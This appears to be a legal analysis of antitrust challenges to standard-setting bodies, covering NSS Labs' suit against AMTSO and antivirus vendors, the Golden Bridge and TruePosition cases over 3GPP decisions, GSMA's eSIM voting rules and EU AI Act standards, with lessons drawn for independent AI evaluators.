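NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO on September 18, 2018. CrowdStrike later left the case, so lawyers also call it NSS Labs v. Symantec.

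NSS Labs alleged that the scheme began in February 2017, the month CrowdStrike went to court in Delaware. According to NSS Labs, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organized a meeting of vendors at a San Francisco conference, where the vendors agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any testing company that did not follow it.

NSS Labs' more specific allegations concerned the weeks around the standard's adoption. On May 19, 2018, Mark Kennedy of Symantec emailed AMTSO's members that Symantec would use the standard for every test it commissioned privately and would not deal with a testing company that did not follow it. Two days later, at an AMTSO meeting in Portland, Oregon, other vendors announced the same policy. The agenda for a June meeting included the item "Driving Adoption: Companies Requiring AMTSO Standards". In September, AMTSO's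 president publicly urged all testers to comply.

A lab can test a vendor's product without being hired by buying a copy. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had also blocked this, through license terms that prohibited comparative testing and barred customers from lending their copies for it. The vendors' refusal to deal threatened NSS Labs' income from private tests, and the license terms threatened its public tests. One vendor acting alone could probably have adopted such a term without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, so NSS Labs had to show that the vendors had agreed on it. Its chief executive, quoted by MSSP Alert, said vendors would want to agree because a vendor that refuses a test alone looks bad to customers, while one that refuses along with many others does not stand out.

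NSS Labs also alleged that AMTSO and its vendor members had agreed to restrict access to VirusTotal, a service with a malware database that vendors and testers used. Only vendors that belonged to AMTSO and used only AMTSO-member testers would have had access. AMTSO had told SecurityWeek that the initial suggestion came from VirusTotal. If testers could not work without the database, the restriction would have resembled the exclusive control of something essential that Pacific failed to show in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*.

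NSS Labs made ten claims. Four were theories under Section 1, and it pleaded each of them twice, once under the per se rule and once under the rule of reason:

- The vendors had organized a group boycott.
- A membership organization had put NSS Labs at a disadvantage.
- The vendors had used that organization to violate antitrust law.
- The organization was anticompetitive by its nature.

The other two claims were under California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, and both sides agreed that these claims would succeed or fail with the federal ones.

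### What the defendants answered

CrowdStrike told SecurityWeek that NSS Labs was a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud. It said it supported independent testing, including public tests, and named AV-Comparatives, SE Labs and MITRE as organizations that had tested its products. CrowdStrike settled before it had to answer the antitrust claims in court.

Symantec also attacked the plaintiff's methods, technical ability and openness. Its narrower legal argument was that courts should judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, and that NSS Labs had not described any harm to competition. Symantec did not challenge the allegation of a conspiracy in its motion to dismiss, perhaps because of Kennedy's email. This was not an admission, because a defendant can attack a complaint on other grounds and deny the facts later.

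ESET had the easiest defense. NSS Labs did not allege that anyone from ESET had attended the February 2017 meeting or that ESET's licenses prohibited testing. ESET was not in the working group that developed the standard, and it voted against the standard. It did have its own quarrel with NSS Labs. In April 2018, an ESET executive wrote that the 2017 results contained inaccuracies, and that NSS Labs had promised to fix them but had not corrected them all.

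AMTSO denied all the claims. It pointed out that it neither sold security products nor hired testers, so it could not withhold business from NSS Labs. It had adopted a voluntary standard after a debate in which NSS Labs took part. It also claimed protection under a federal statute that courts had rarely interpreted.

### The Act of 2004 and the balance of interests

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason, rather than the per se rule, when someone sues certain standards bodies over their standards development activity. A body that notifies the government can also reduce the damages it might owe.

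The statute protects only a standards development organization (SDO). An SDO plans, develops, establishes or coordinates voluntary consensus standards, and its procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. It is not illegal for a consortium to lack one of these, but if it is sued, ordinary antitrust law applies.

An SDO's members do not automatically share its protection under the Act. Symantec and ESET asked the court to extend that protection to them. But *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development* (Baron and Larouche, 2019) quotes a congressional report according to which the Act was not meant to change how antitrust law treats participants in an SDO's work. The Act may therefore not cover an agreement among AI developers in a qualifying SDO to refuse an evaluator.

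Congress did not define balance of interests in the Act. It referred to the 1998 version of Circular A-119, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how to use private standards. That version lists balance among the required attributes but defines only consensus. Congress's findings in the Act give some guidance by calling for interests to be balanced so that no "single group of interested persons" dominates. In 2016, OMB added a definition that requires meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions.

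The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private body that accredits US standards developers. Under its historical criteria for balance, no interest category may have more than a third of the seats on a body that decides on safety-related standards, or a majority on other bodies. Vendors made up about three quarters of AMTSO's members, so they would have exceeded both limits if its whole membership counted as the deciding body. However, ANSI treats balance as a goal and requires developers only to try to recruit the missing groups.

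### The Justice Department's argument and an illustrative vote

On June 26, 2019, after the hearing on the motions to dismiss, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement of interest that surprised AMTSO's lawyers. The Department urged the court not to assume that AMTSO was a standards development organization (SDO) and dismiss the per se claims on that basis.

The department argued that AMTSO should have to prove with specific facts that it qualified. The department knew of no earlier decision on who bears this burden, but reasoned that a standards body knows its own procedures best and that courts read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly. AMTSO had merely asserted that it met each requirement, and it had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. The department thought that even if NSS Labs bore the burden, its complaint raised enough doubt about the balance of interests for the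 claims to go forward.

The department regarded balance as the requirement that makes the other requirements effective. If one group dominates, its members have little to disagree about, so they are unlikely to need the appeals process or be slowed by a consensus rule. It gave a 70 percent voting threshold as an example of a rule that such a group can get around.

Suppose a group has 75 vendors and 25 testers, which is about AMTSO's ratio, and a standard needs 70 percent of the votes. If everyone votes, the vendors can adopt a standard that every tester opposes, with five votes to spare. The testers need six vendors on their side to block a standard and 45 to adopt one of their own. Raising the threshold to 76 percent would force the vendors to win over at least one tester, but it would also let any 25 members, such as a third of the vendors, block any standard.

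Counting the two groups separately works better. AMTSO's *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, Inc* (2023) require a test-related standard to win the votes of half the testers and half the other company members who vote at the meeting. In the example, that is 13 testers and 38 vendors. These 51 votes are well short of 70, but the vendors can no longer pass a standard alone. Half of each group must also be represented for the vote to count, and each group elects four of the eight directors.

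Baron and Larouche found the separate count in AMTSO's May 2019 bylaws, eight months after NSS Labs sued. AMTSO had amended its bylaws in March 2019, and it is unclear whether the separate count applied to the May 2018 vote.

An AI consortium that copied the rule would need to define "tester" carefully. Under AMTSO's bylaws, a tester is a company that earns more than half of its revenue from anti-malware testing or test reports. A nonprofit AI evaluator funded by grants would fail an equivalent definition, and its vote would count with the developers'. A testing firm that a developer had bought could still pass if it remained a separate company. AMTSO limits members under common control to a quarter of the board's voting power, but that limit does not apply when members vote on a standard. Even independent testers may hesitate to vote against the companies that pay them.

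### The order of August 13, 2019

Judge Beth Labson Freeman granted all three motions to dismiss. To rule on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly show a violation. The judge can ignore conclusions that no alleged facts support, and Freeman found many in NSS Labs's complaint.

**Conspiracy.** Freeman held that NSS Labs had alleged nothing to suggest that ESET joined a conspiracy. She considered ESET's undisputed vote against the standard. At the hearing, NSS Labs' lawyer said ESET voted no because it wanted a stricter standard. But this was not in the complaint, and Freeman did not see how a vote against the standard made it likely that ESET had plotted to impose it. The claims against AMTSO failed for a similar reason, because it had only adopted a standard by a vote of its members. She did not need to decide whether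 Symantec had conspired with anyone.

**The per se claims.** The defendants argued that the Supreme Court had mostly applied the per se rule to boycotts meant to hurt competitors, and that NSS Labs did not compete with any of the defendants. NSS Labs cited *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers refused to represent poor criminal defendants until the District of Columbia paid them more. Judge Freeman accepted that the victim of a per se violation need not be a competitor. But the lawyers had in effect fixed a price, and NSS Labs did not allege price-fixing. She also found no case in which a court had applied the per se rule to standard-setting of this kind.

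She then went through the three traits that courts take from *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*:

- **A plausible benefit to competition.** Freeman found one in the foreword to the standard, where AMTSO says that communication makes tests fairer. NSS Labs wanted her to wait for evidence before accepting this. Courts in her district had gone both ways on that question, and she decided not to wait.
- **Loss of something essential.** The standard was voluntary for NSS Labs and for its customers. NSS Labs seemed to argue that it needed access to every product on the market, but it gave no specific facts to show that Symantec's or ESET's license terms had cut it off.
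- **A dominant position.** Freeman could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1 percent or 100 percent of NSS Labs' potential customers among vendors. AMTSO was not in the market at all.

NSS Labs objected that its case did not depend on the standard alone, because the vendors had also agreed to boycott anyone who did not follow it. Freeman read the complaint as alleging that the vendors had created the standard as a pretext for the boycott, so she thought the standard's benefits counted against the whole theory. She let NSS Labs try again with a claim that did not rest on the standard.

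This is the least convincing part of the order. A standard is voluntary for a tester only if its customers are free to ignore it, and NSS Labs had alleged that the customers agreed among themselves not to ignore it. A good reason for writing the standard may not justify enforcing it jointly. The Justice Department drew the same distinction in its 2025 filing on the Trusted News Initiative. Freeman's reasoning is more convincing for AMTSO, which had not refused to hire anybody.

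Under the rule of reason, NSS Labs had to describe a market, the defendants' power in it and an antitrust injury. It named four national markets: endpoint protection, an advanced form of it, and the testing of each. But it did not say what buyers could use instead, so Freeman could not determine the boundaries of any of these markets. It also alleged no facts about the defendants' power in them.

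An AI evaluator would have to do the same, explaining, for example, whether a developer could replace an outside cyber evaluation with its own staff's testing or a cheap public benchmark. Market power could be easier to show than it was for NSS Labs, since few companies build frontier models and the evaluator could list which of them had joined the refusal.

To show antitrust injury, NSS Labs said that it had lost revenue because it would not follow the standard. Freeman answered that it had not linked this loss to any harm to competition. According to JD Supra's summary, NSS Labs also alleged that buyers generally cannot judge security products for themselves and need tests that vendors do not control. That allegation supplied part of the link, but NSS Labs would also have had to show that the boycott left those buyers with fewer or worse tests. This was harder to show because its complaint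 said that it was still testing without advance notice. Freeman concluded that the adoption of the standard by itself, as distinct from the alleged boycott, had not caused NSS Labs an antitrust injury.

She added that a standards body can violate antitrust law if someone coerces it, and she cited the packed meeting in *Allied Tube* as an example of misconduct. NSS Labs had alleged nothing like that and had lost an apparently legitimate vote. An AI evaluator that complains only of being outvoted should expect the same ruling.

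Freeman did not decide whether AMTSO was an SDO under the 2004 Act, because the per se claims failed regardless. She said the question might involve factual issues, and noted that the standard dealt with the exchange of information and did not prescribe a method of testing. She may have been hinting that the standard itself, and not only AMTSO's membership, fit the Act poorly. She also did not decide who has to prove that a body qualifies as an SDO, or whether advance notice makes tests worse.

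### How the lawsuit ended

Freeman gave NSS Labs until September 12, 2019 to fix its complaint, and the company filed a new one, though sources disagree on when. Her later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2020), dates the filing to August 31. MLex's *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others* (2019) appeared on September 12, and Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, put the filing in October. The court's date is probably the most reliable because it comes with a docket number. The new complaint again accused the vendors of refusing to deal with testers that did not meet the standard. In late October the defendants asked Freeman to dismiss it too, and Symantec argued that it contained nothing new, according to Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al*.

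She never ruled on it, because NSS Labs withdrew all its claims on December 3, 2019, the day before its response was due. NSS Labs said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced over the past year, that vendors were working better with testers, and that the market had changed. AMTSO welcomed the withdrawal but called the suit disruptive, expensive and without merit, and would not say whether it had changed anything because of the suit. The timing suggests that NSS Labs also doubted its chances. But AMTSO's bylaws give testers more protection than the complaint described, so NSS Labs's explanation may have been sincere.

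AMTSO then asked for its attorney's fees under a California law against suits meant to silence people. Freeman refused in April 2020 because AMTSO had asked her to strike the state claims only if she denied the motion to dismiss, and she had never had to decide that motion. An AI consortium with a small budget may find this the most worrying part of the case, because AMTSO defeated the claims and still had to pay its lawyers.

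CrowdStrike had left the case in May 2019 under a confidential settlement, which also ended its other lawsuits with NSS Labs. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reported that NSS Labs retracted its 2017 test results for CrowdStrike's product, admitted that they were incomplete and apologized. The retraction gives some support to the vendors' complaint about the quality of NSS Labs' work. A vendor may have had a good reason not to hire NSS Labs, but that would not excuse an agreement among vendors not to hire it.

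NSS Labs also became gentler with vendors. In its 2019 group test it hid the names of those that scored badly, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". The company closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

### Two views of the Justice Department's argument

The economist Justus Baron and the law professor Pierre Larouche agreed with the department that a body must have a balance of interests before it can use the 2004 Act. But they thought the department was wrong to focus on the make-up of AMTSO's membership, since an open organization cannot easily control who joins. If vendors also outnumber testers in the industry, as AMTSO claimed, it could have equalized their numbers only by turning vendors away, which would have violated the Act's requirement of openness.

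They also separate two problems that the department had treated as one. One is the manipulation of a vote between rival products, as in *Allied Tube*. A standards body exists to choose between such products, so nobody can expect it to give steel and plastic equal weight. The other is balance of interests, which concerns groups that do business with each other, such as producers and users, or vendors and testers. Each group might use a standard to reduce competition among its own members at the other's expense. For example, vendors might agree on the terms under which they will accept a test.

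On this view, a body can achieve balance in several ways. It can let every group take part at each stage and seriously try to resolve well-founded objections, which is what most standards bodies mean by consensus, rather than a percentage of votes. Or it can count each group's votes separately, as AMTSO's bylaws do, which Baron and Larouche considered adequate in principle. Testers had also served in AMTSO's working group, and one of them had run the public pilot test.

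AMTSO's lawyers, from the firm Schwabe, had a more practical objection. They wrote that the Act will be of little use if standards bodies must prove at trial that they qualify, since most have small budgets and volunteer officers. AMTSO had told the court that the department's reading would "eviscerate" the Act. The lawyers were pleased that Freeman had dismissed the case early, and they advised other groups to state the benefits to competition in the standard itself and to make clear everywhere that it is voluntary.

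The cost is real, but the lawyers exaggerate what the department's reading would take away. The Act does not stop lawsuits, so even a body that qualifies immediately has to defend itself under the rule of reason, which is usually the expensive part. A judge could also decide before trial whether the body qualifies, in many cases from its bylaws and voting records. Baron and Larouche took no firm position on who should bear the burden of proof, but they saw good reasons for putting it on the plaintiff. The department's case for putting it on the standards body seems stronger as long as the body's records are private.

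The advice about wording is shrewd, and it exposes a weakness in the ruling. If a statement of good intentions in the foreword is enough to defeat a per se claim, every consortium will write one. Baron and Larouche thought Freeman might have been too lenient. A nominally voluntary standard can become binding through the way companies and governments use it, and her approach implied that the quality of a group's procedures might not matter. Baron and Larouche would have courts examine those procedures more closely whenever a standard could bind an industry.

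### How far the ruling reaches

A federal district court's decision does not bind other courts, or even other judges in the same district, though they may follow Freeman's reasoning if they find it persuasive. No appeals court reviewed her decision, and NSS Labs withdrew its claims without prejudice, so it kept the right to sue again. Freeman ruled on the complaint, before either side had to hand over emails or testify. Her order is therefore not evidence that the vendors did not conspire, or that boycotting a testing company is lawful.

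The case is a good guide to what a judge may expect in the next complaint. An AI evaluator should name the developers that refused to deal with it and state their share of spending on the kind of test it sells. It should identify who agreed to the refusal and when, and attach any message like Kennedy's. If a developer's terms of service prohibit independent testing, it should quote the clause. It also needs at least one insurer, agency or business customer that can no longer get a test it wants.

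The facts might favor an AI evaluator more than they did NSS Labs. NSS Labs could keep testing because endpoint protection was on sale to the public, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. If the main developers jointly withheld that permission from evaluators outside their standard, a judge would have trouble calling the standard voluntary.

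## Mobile phone standards: technologies left out and a voting system rewritten

NSS Labs objected to a standard that its customers wanted to impose on it. An evaluator may instead find that a standard leaves out its method. Some of the most useful disputes over such omissions involve mobile phones. A phone has to work with many companies' networks, so manufacturers build to common standards, and a feature outside the standard is very hard to sell. Many of these standards come from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a nonprofit consortium with hundreds of member companies. Two technology companies sued over its decisions, with different results.

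### Golden Bridge: a feature nobody used

Golden Bridge Technology owned patents on the Common Packet Channel (CPCH), a way to send packets of data between a phone and a base station. 3GPP adopted CPCH as an optional feature in 1999. In *Golden Bridge Technology Inc v. Motorola Inc*, Judge Garza (2008) noted that two companies had taken licenses since then, but neither had used CPCH or tested it in the field.

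In 2004, members of the 3GPP group responsible for the standard wanted to simplify it by removing old and unused features. At a meeting in Scottsdale, Arizona, two members presented a list of candidates for removal that did not include CPCH. Several companies, including Motorola, Ericsson and Qualcomm, discussed by email whether to add it. They could not agree and left it off, apparently because they feared including it would prevent consensus on the list. At the next full meeting, in Tokyo, an Ericsson representative proposed adding CPCH to the list. The carrier Cingular, which used to support CPCH, now favored removing it, and nobody objected. The members unanimously approved the removal at a later meeting in Quebec.

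Golden Bridge belonged to 3GPP but missed all of these meetings. Under 3GPP's rules, a single objection would have blocked the change unless 71 percent of the members at a later full meeting voted for it. Golden Bridge could also have appealed to 3GPP's top body. Instead it sued shortly before the Quebec meeting, alleging that the companies had conspired to remove CPCH and shut it out of the market. It sought more than $1 billion in damages, which the court could have tripled, according to McKool Smith, the law firm that represented Ericsson.

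This case got further than NSS Labs's did. Golden Bridge had the companies' emails, and the trial judge ruled on the evidence. At that stage, a plaintiff without direct proof of an agreement needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The emails came closer to showing that they had acted independently. The companies disliked CPCH for different reasons and wanted to remove it at different times. They also disagreed about adding it to the list, the step that Golden Bridge called the conspiracy. Lucent, another defendant, had criticized CPCH only in internal emails. Garza contrasted this evidence with an earlier case in which emails referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" not to deal with a company.

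Golden Bridge also argued that the companies had motives to conspire, because they wanted to avoid royalties and promote their own technology. But none of them had ever paid royalties for CPCH, and they could avoid paying by not using it. Garza also reasoned that a company with a competing technology has its own reason to vote for removal and does not need to conspire. This reasoning makes conspiracy harder for plaintiffs to prove, because an obvious selfish motive can explain a member's vote without one.

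The appeals court therefore upheld the trial judge's decision for the companies. Garza repeated the court's earlier view that a standards body must exclude some products and that the threat of triple damages could discourage people from writing useful standards. He also distanced the court from the trial judge's conclusion that the removal would have been unlawful per se if Golden Bridge had proved an agreement. The same court had held in 1988 that a standards body's refusal to certify a product was not a per se violation.

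### TruePosition: competitors in the chair

TruePosition sold equipment that locates mobile phones, for example when someone calls an ambulance. Its method, Uplink Time Difference of Arrival (UTDOA), calculates a phone's position from differences in when its signal reaches receivers at several cell towers. Other methods relied on calculations in the phone, so they worked only with phones equipped for them. TruePosition's receivers had to work with the radio equipment on the towers, and the largest suppliers of that equipment in the US were Ericsson and Alcatel-Lucent. 3GPP's standards for second- and third-generation networks supported UTDOA. The dispute was about the fourth generation, LTE.

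Judge Kelly (2012), in *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company*, summarized the company's allegations, which covered more than two years of meetings:

- In December 2008, Qualcomm, Ericsson, Alcatel-Lucent and nine other members proposed a different method, OTDOA, for the LTE standard. The proposal expressly left out UTDOA and arrived after the deadline. The chairman, an Alcatel-Lucent employee, accepted it.
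- In March 2009, TruePosition asked the members to add UTDOA. An Ericsson representative insisted that the request go to a working group that he chaired. He then delayed the evaluation for three months and required TruePosition to prove that UTDOA had benefits over other methods.
- The companies submitted sham simulations of UTDOA's performance. At a meeting in October 2010, the chairman accepted a paper that Ericsson had posted moments earlier.

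OTDOA became part of the standard in June 2010. 3GPP agreed to start work on UTDOA that December, for a release it did not expect before September 2012.

According to TruePosition, 3GPP's rules required chairmen to be impartial and members to circulate technical papers well before each meeting. TruePosition said it complained twice to the standards bodies' general counsel without result. In July 2011 it sued the three companies, as well as 3GPP and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which provides 3GPP with staff and offices.

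Kelly dismissed the complaint in January 2012. He required facts that made an agreement more likely than independent action. TruePosition's main exhibit, the joint proposal of 2008, showed that the companies had cooperated openly on OTDOA, but he would have had to infer that they had also agreed to keep UTDOA out. He cited *Golden Bridge* to show that standards bodies normally exclude some things. Cravath, the law firm that represented Qualcomm, reported that he also found too little to suggest that the companies had a motive to conspire or had acted against their own interests. He held that TruePosition had not shown that the court had jurisdiction over ETSI. But he let the company look for more evidence of jurisdiction and rewrite its claims against the other defendants, according to Courthouse News.

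In August 2012 Kelly allowed the new complaint to proceed, finding that its allegations, read together, raised "a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence of an illegal agreement" (Cablefax, 2012). He added that he did not have to find the allegations probable, which seems more lenient than his approach in January. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Standard-Setting Organizations Can Be Risky Business for Their Members* (2013), he relied on the claim that the companies had used their roles in 3GPP to reach an agreement.

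In October 2012, in *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Co*, Judge Kelly also refused to dismiss the claim against 3GPP, relying on the chairmen's apparent authority, as in *Hydrolevel*. According to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, it made no difference whether 3GPP itself had known about the alleged misconduct.

TruePosition also faced counterclaims for breach of contract. Fair (2013), in *TruePosition Dodges Counterclaims In Wireless Collusion Row*, reported that these failed because the terms of the consortium's governing agreement were too vague. Similar vagueness could prevent an evaluator from enforcing a consortium's rules as a contract, so an evaluator should read the rules closely before joining.

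Ericsson settled without paying anything, and TruePosition withdrew its allegations of wrongdoing, according to Evertiq's *TruePosition and Ericsson settle antitrust litigation*. TruePosition's chief executive said the lawsuit had achieved its main aim because the LTE standard fully covered UTDOA as of June 2014. OTDOA had been covered four years earlier. 3GPP also settled, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company* (2014). Neither settlement established whether the chairmen had conspired.

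### Losing a vote and being denied a fair process

Golden Bridge and TruePosition both sued over decisions of the same consortium, and Ericsson and Qualcomm were defendants in both cases. But in *Golden Bridge* the members seem to have followed the rules. Ericsson made its proposal openly, and the members approved it in several steps. Golden Bridge could have objected at any of them. TruePosition did attend, object and complain. It alleged that chairmen who worked for its competitors repeatedly broke the rules, always to its disadvantage.

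The technologies also differed in how widely they were used. Nobody used CPCH, so it was plausible that each member had an innocent reason for removing it. UTDOA was already in wide use in the United States, and a major US carrier defended it at a 3GPP meeting in 2011. A committee can still reject a widely used technology, but it needs a better reason than simplifying the standard.

A fair process can therefore end in a rejection that every member wanted for selfish reasons, and antitrust law will usually allow it. Broken rules help a plaintiff because they can be hard to explain unless the participants coordinated. But they do not prove a violation by themselves, since a chairman who bends the rules for his own employer may not have agreed with anyone else to do so. The Supreme Court had already said in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that unfair procedure alone is not a violation, and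 Kelly dismissed TruePosition's first complaint even though it alleged a great deal of misconduct.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Golden Bridge, because it lost after obtaining the defendants' emails, while TruePosition only had to show that it deserved to see such evidence. TruePosition might have lost too if its evidence had turned out to be as weak.

### How mobile operators controlled the eSIM standard

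A SIM card identifies a phone to a mobile operator's network, and a customer who changes operators usually has to replace it. An eSIM does the same thing but can download a new operator's profile over the internet. This lets travelers switch to a local operator within minutes. It also makes it easier for new companies to win customers, which gives established operators a reason to be wary of eSIMs.

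They also controlled the body that wrote the eSIM standard. GSMA, a trade association in London, had close to 400 operators and about as many other companies as members in 2019, but only operators could be full members or sit on its board. According to *U.S. Justice Dept closes antitrust probe over wireless carrier-switching technology*, Reuters and others reported in April 2018 that the Justice Department was investigating possible coordination by AT&T, Verizon and GSMA. Makan Delrahim, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, described the investigation's findings in *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (November 2019).

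A committee of operators decided what the standard had to achieve. A second committee, which included phone manufacturers, then designed it. All participants voted on the requirements and the design by simple majority, but one group of operators supervised the two committees and another had to approve the result. GSMA reassured its operators that letting outsiders vote was harmless, because a group of senior operator executives had the final say. A GSMA executive told a US operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use".

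Delrahim objected to three features of the standard, version two of which was in use at the time:

- Every compliant phone had to let an operator lock it to that operator's network.
- The user had to confirm each switch between operators, so a phone could not move automatically to a cheaper or stronger network.
- Only one operator's profile could be active at a time.

He accepted that several active profiles would be technically difficult at present, but thought that prohibiting them removed the incentive to solve the problem. He considered the lock the worst of the three because eSIMs would work without it. A GSMA executive had listed some of the operators' demands in an email and admitted that in any other forum "very few of these points would be agreed to".

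Some North American operators wanted an even more durable lock. They lost a vote on it in the regular process, which included companies from other regions. They then tried to make it mandatory in North America through GSMA's regional group, where only operators took part.

Phone manufacturers would have found it hard to ignore the standard, because operators sold the vast majority of smartphones in the United States and controlled the PTCRB, a certification body that tested whether phones complied. Until recently, PTCRB members had to agree not to distribute uncertified phones. The PTCRB dropped this boycott rule after the department raised concerns about it. Together, the common standard and the boycott rule made it much harder for a manufacturer to refuse one operator's demand for a lock and sell its phones through another, as it could have done in an ordinary negotiation.

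The department never sued GSMA, so no court tested these findings, though the emails make them fairly convincing. GSMA told reporters that the letter was "conclusive" evidence that the department had found no violation, according to Next TV's *Justice Ends GSMA eSIM Standards Investigation*. That overstates what Delrahim said, which was only that the department did not currently intend to challenge GSMA's new procedure. He called the old process "deeply flawed" and reserved the right to sue later.

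### GSMA's new voting rules

GSMA had proposed the procedure, called AA.35, in July 2019, while under investigation. Its lawyer, Timothy Cornell, attached the draft to *The GSM Association Request for Business Review Letter* (2019). AA.35 covers standards that affect both operators and other companies. An Issuing Group writes each standard, and a single Approving Group accepts or rejects it. Both groups must first seek consensus, which the draft defines as substantial agreement, meaning more than a simple majority but not necessarily everyone. If a group can't reach consensus, it votes.

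| | Issuing Group (drafting) | Approving Group (final approval) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any GSMA member, and any outside organization with a direct interest that signs an agreement and pays a fee | 12 to 30 operators and 12 to 30 non-operators |
| Votes | One per company group | One per company group |
| Votes needed | At least 71% of votes cast, not counting abstentions | More than 50% of votes cast among operators, and more than 50% among non-operators, not counting abstentions |
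| Minimum turnout | None, unless the group agrees to require one third | At least half of the company groups on each side |

A company group is a company and everything under common control with it, so an operator cannot gain extra votes through subsidiaries. Allied could not have enrolled 155 voters under such a rule. To vote in an Issuing Group, a company must also have joined before the vote was announced. It must either have attended two of the last three meetings, or register at least five working days ahead and attend a briefing.

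Operators can still meet the 71 percent threshold alone if enough of them join an Issuing Group, as vendors could in the AMTSO example. The group must tell the Approving Group if any one kind of participant forms a majority, but it can keep working. The main protection is the separate count of operators and non-operators in the final vote, which resembles the one in AMTSO's bylaws. Suppose the Approving Group has 30 operators and 12 non-operators. If everyone votes for or against a standard, it needs the support of 16 operators and 7 non-operators to pass. If only half of each side votes, 8 operators and 4 non-operators are enough, so non-operators can lose much of their advantage by not voting.

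Several other rules deal with problems from the eSIM dispute. In both bodies, either the chairman or the deputy must come from an operator and the other from a different kind of company, though the Approving Group can allow exceptions for an Issuing Group. Anyone who votes no must give reasons. The Approving Group cannot rewrite a standard, but only it can change the procedure, again with a majority on both sides. Companies, including outsiders with a direct interest, can appeal if they think a group broke the rules. The appeal goes to a panel of three people who were not involved in the matter. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third. The panel hears complaints about procedure and does not decide which technology is better.

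Any member can propose a new standard, but only GSMA's Technology Group, which consists of senior operator executives, can start the work. The Approving Group can refuse a project that the Technology Group has started but cannot start one. Operators thus kept control over starting new work, which Delrahim did not mention in his list of improvements. The separate count also lets either side block a standard, so a manufacturer still needs the operators' support for its proposal.

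Delrahim wrote that other organizations may choose procedures different from AA.35, and that the department would watch how AA.35 worked in practice. He also warned that agreements members make outside the process remain open to challenge, however well the voting rules are written.

### When AI developers decline to adopt a method

Suppose an evaluator tests how much AI models can help with cyberattacks by pairing each model with a human specialist, and asks a committee of AI developers to add this method to an evaluation standard. The developers prefer an automated test and vote no. Emails show that most of them found the evaluator's test expensive and worried that it would produce higher danger scores.

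On these facts the evaluator would probably lose, as Golden Bridge did. Each developer had its own reason to vote against the method, and even the worry about high scores, though not admirable, explains the vote without a conspiracy. The evaluator would have a stronger case with an email in which the developers promised one another to vote no, or with a vote that made no sense for a developer acting alone, such as a vote against a method it already used and whose results it advertised.

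An evaluator would have a stronger case if the chairman worked for a developer that sold the automated test, sent the evaluator's proposal to a subcommittee he also led, and required proof of accuracy only from the evaluator. If employees of other developers helped him, the evaluator could argue that they had coordinated, and its lawsuit might proceed far enough for it to obtain their emails. The evaluator should object at the time, ask for its objection to be recorded in the minutes, and use any available appeal. The court noted that Golden Bridge had done none of this, but it decided the case on the lack of evidence of an agreement.

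Counting votes separately would help evaluators less than they might hope. If a consortium copied GSMA and divided its approving body into developers and everyone else, evaluators could share a voting group with cloud companies, insurers and business customers. They might be able to block a standard that harmed all members of that group, but they could not force developers to accept a method.

The developers would also have a weaker excuse than phone companies for insisting on a single method. Two phones that use different signals may not work on the same network, whereas a developer can run two cyber tests on the same model and publish both results. A common test makes scores easier to compare, which is a reason to require it as a minimum but much less of a reason to reject additional tests. If the developers also agreed not to accept or publish results from any other method, they would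 be treating evaluators roughly as the PTCRB's members had agreed to treat uncertified phones.

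## European standards for the AI Act: national delegations, votes and Article 101

European standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations in Brussels. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and countries vote on the final text of each standard. Neither developers nor evaluators have a vote at that stage, so developers cannot simply outvote an evaluator the way the vendors in AMTSO outvoted NSS Labs.

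The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to show it. An evaluator's own test does not give its customers this protection, however good the test is.

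The standards now being developed cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity. An evaluator that tests hiring software therefore has more at stake in these standards than one that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. But the Commission's request covers ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and the methods chosen for these could spread to general-purpose models.

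### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, is the furthest along of the standards. It sets out how a company should organize governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). That makes it closer to an audit standard than an evaluation standard.

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it with a revised one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they had set up in June 2021. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission rejected it as a substitute because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. Auditors who had built a business on certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably have preferred the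 Commission to accept it, but the decision was made by the regulator rather than a rival.

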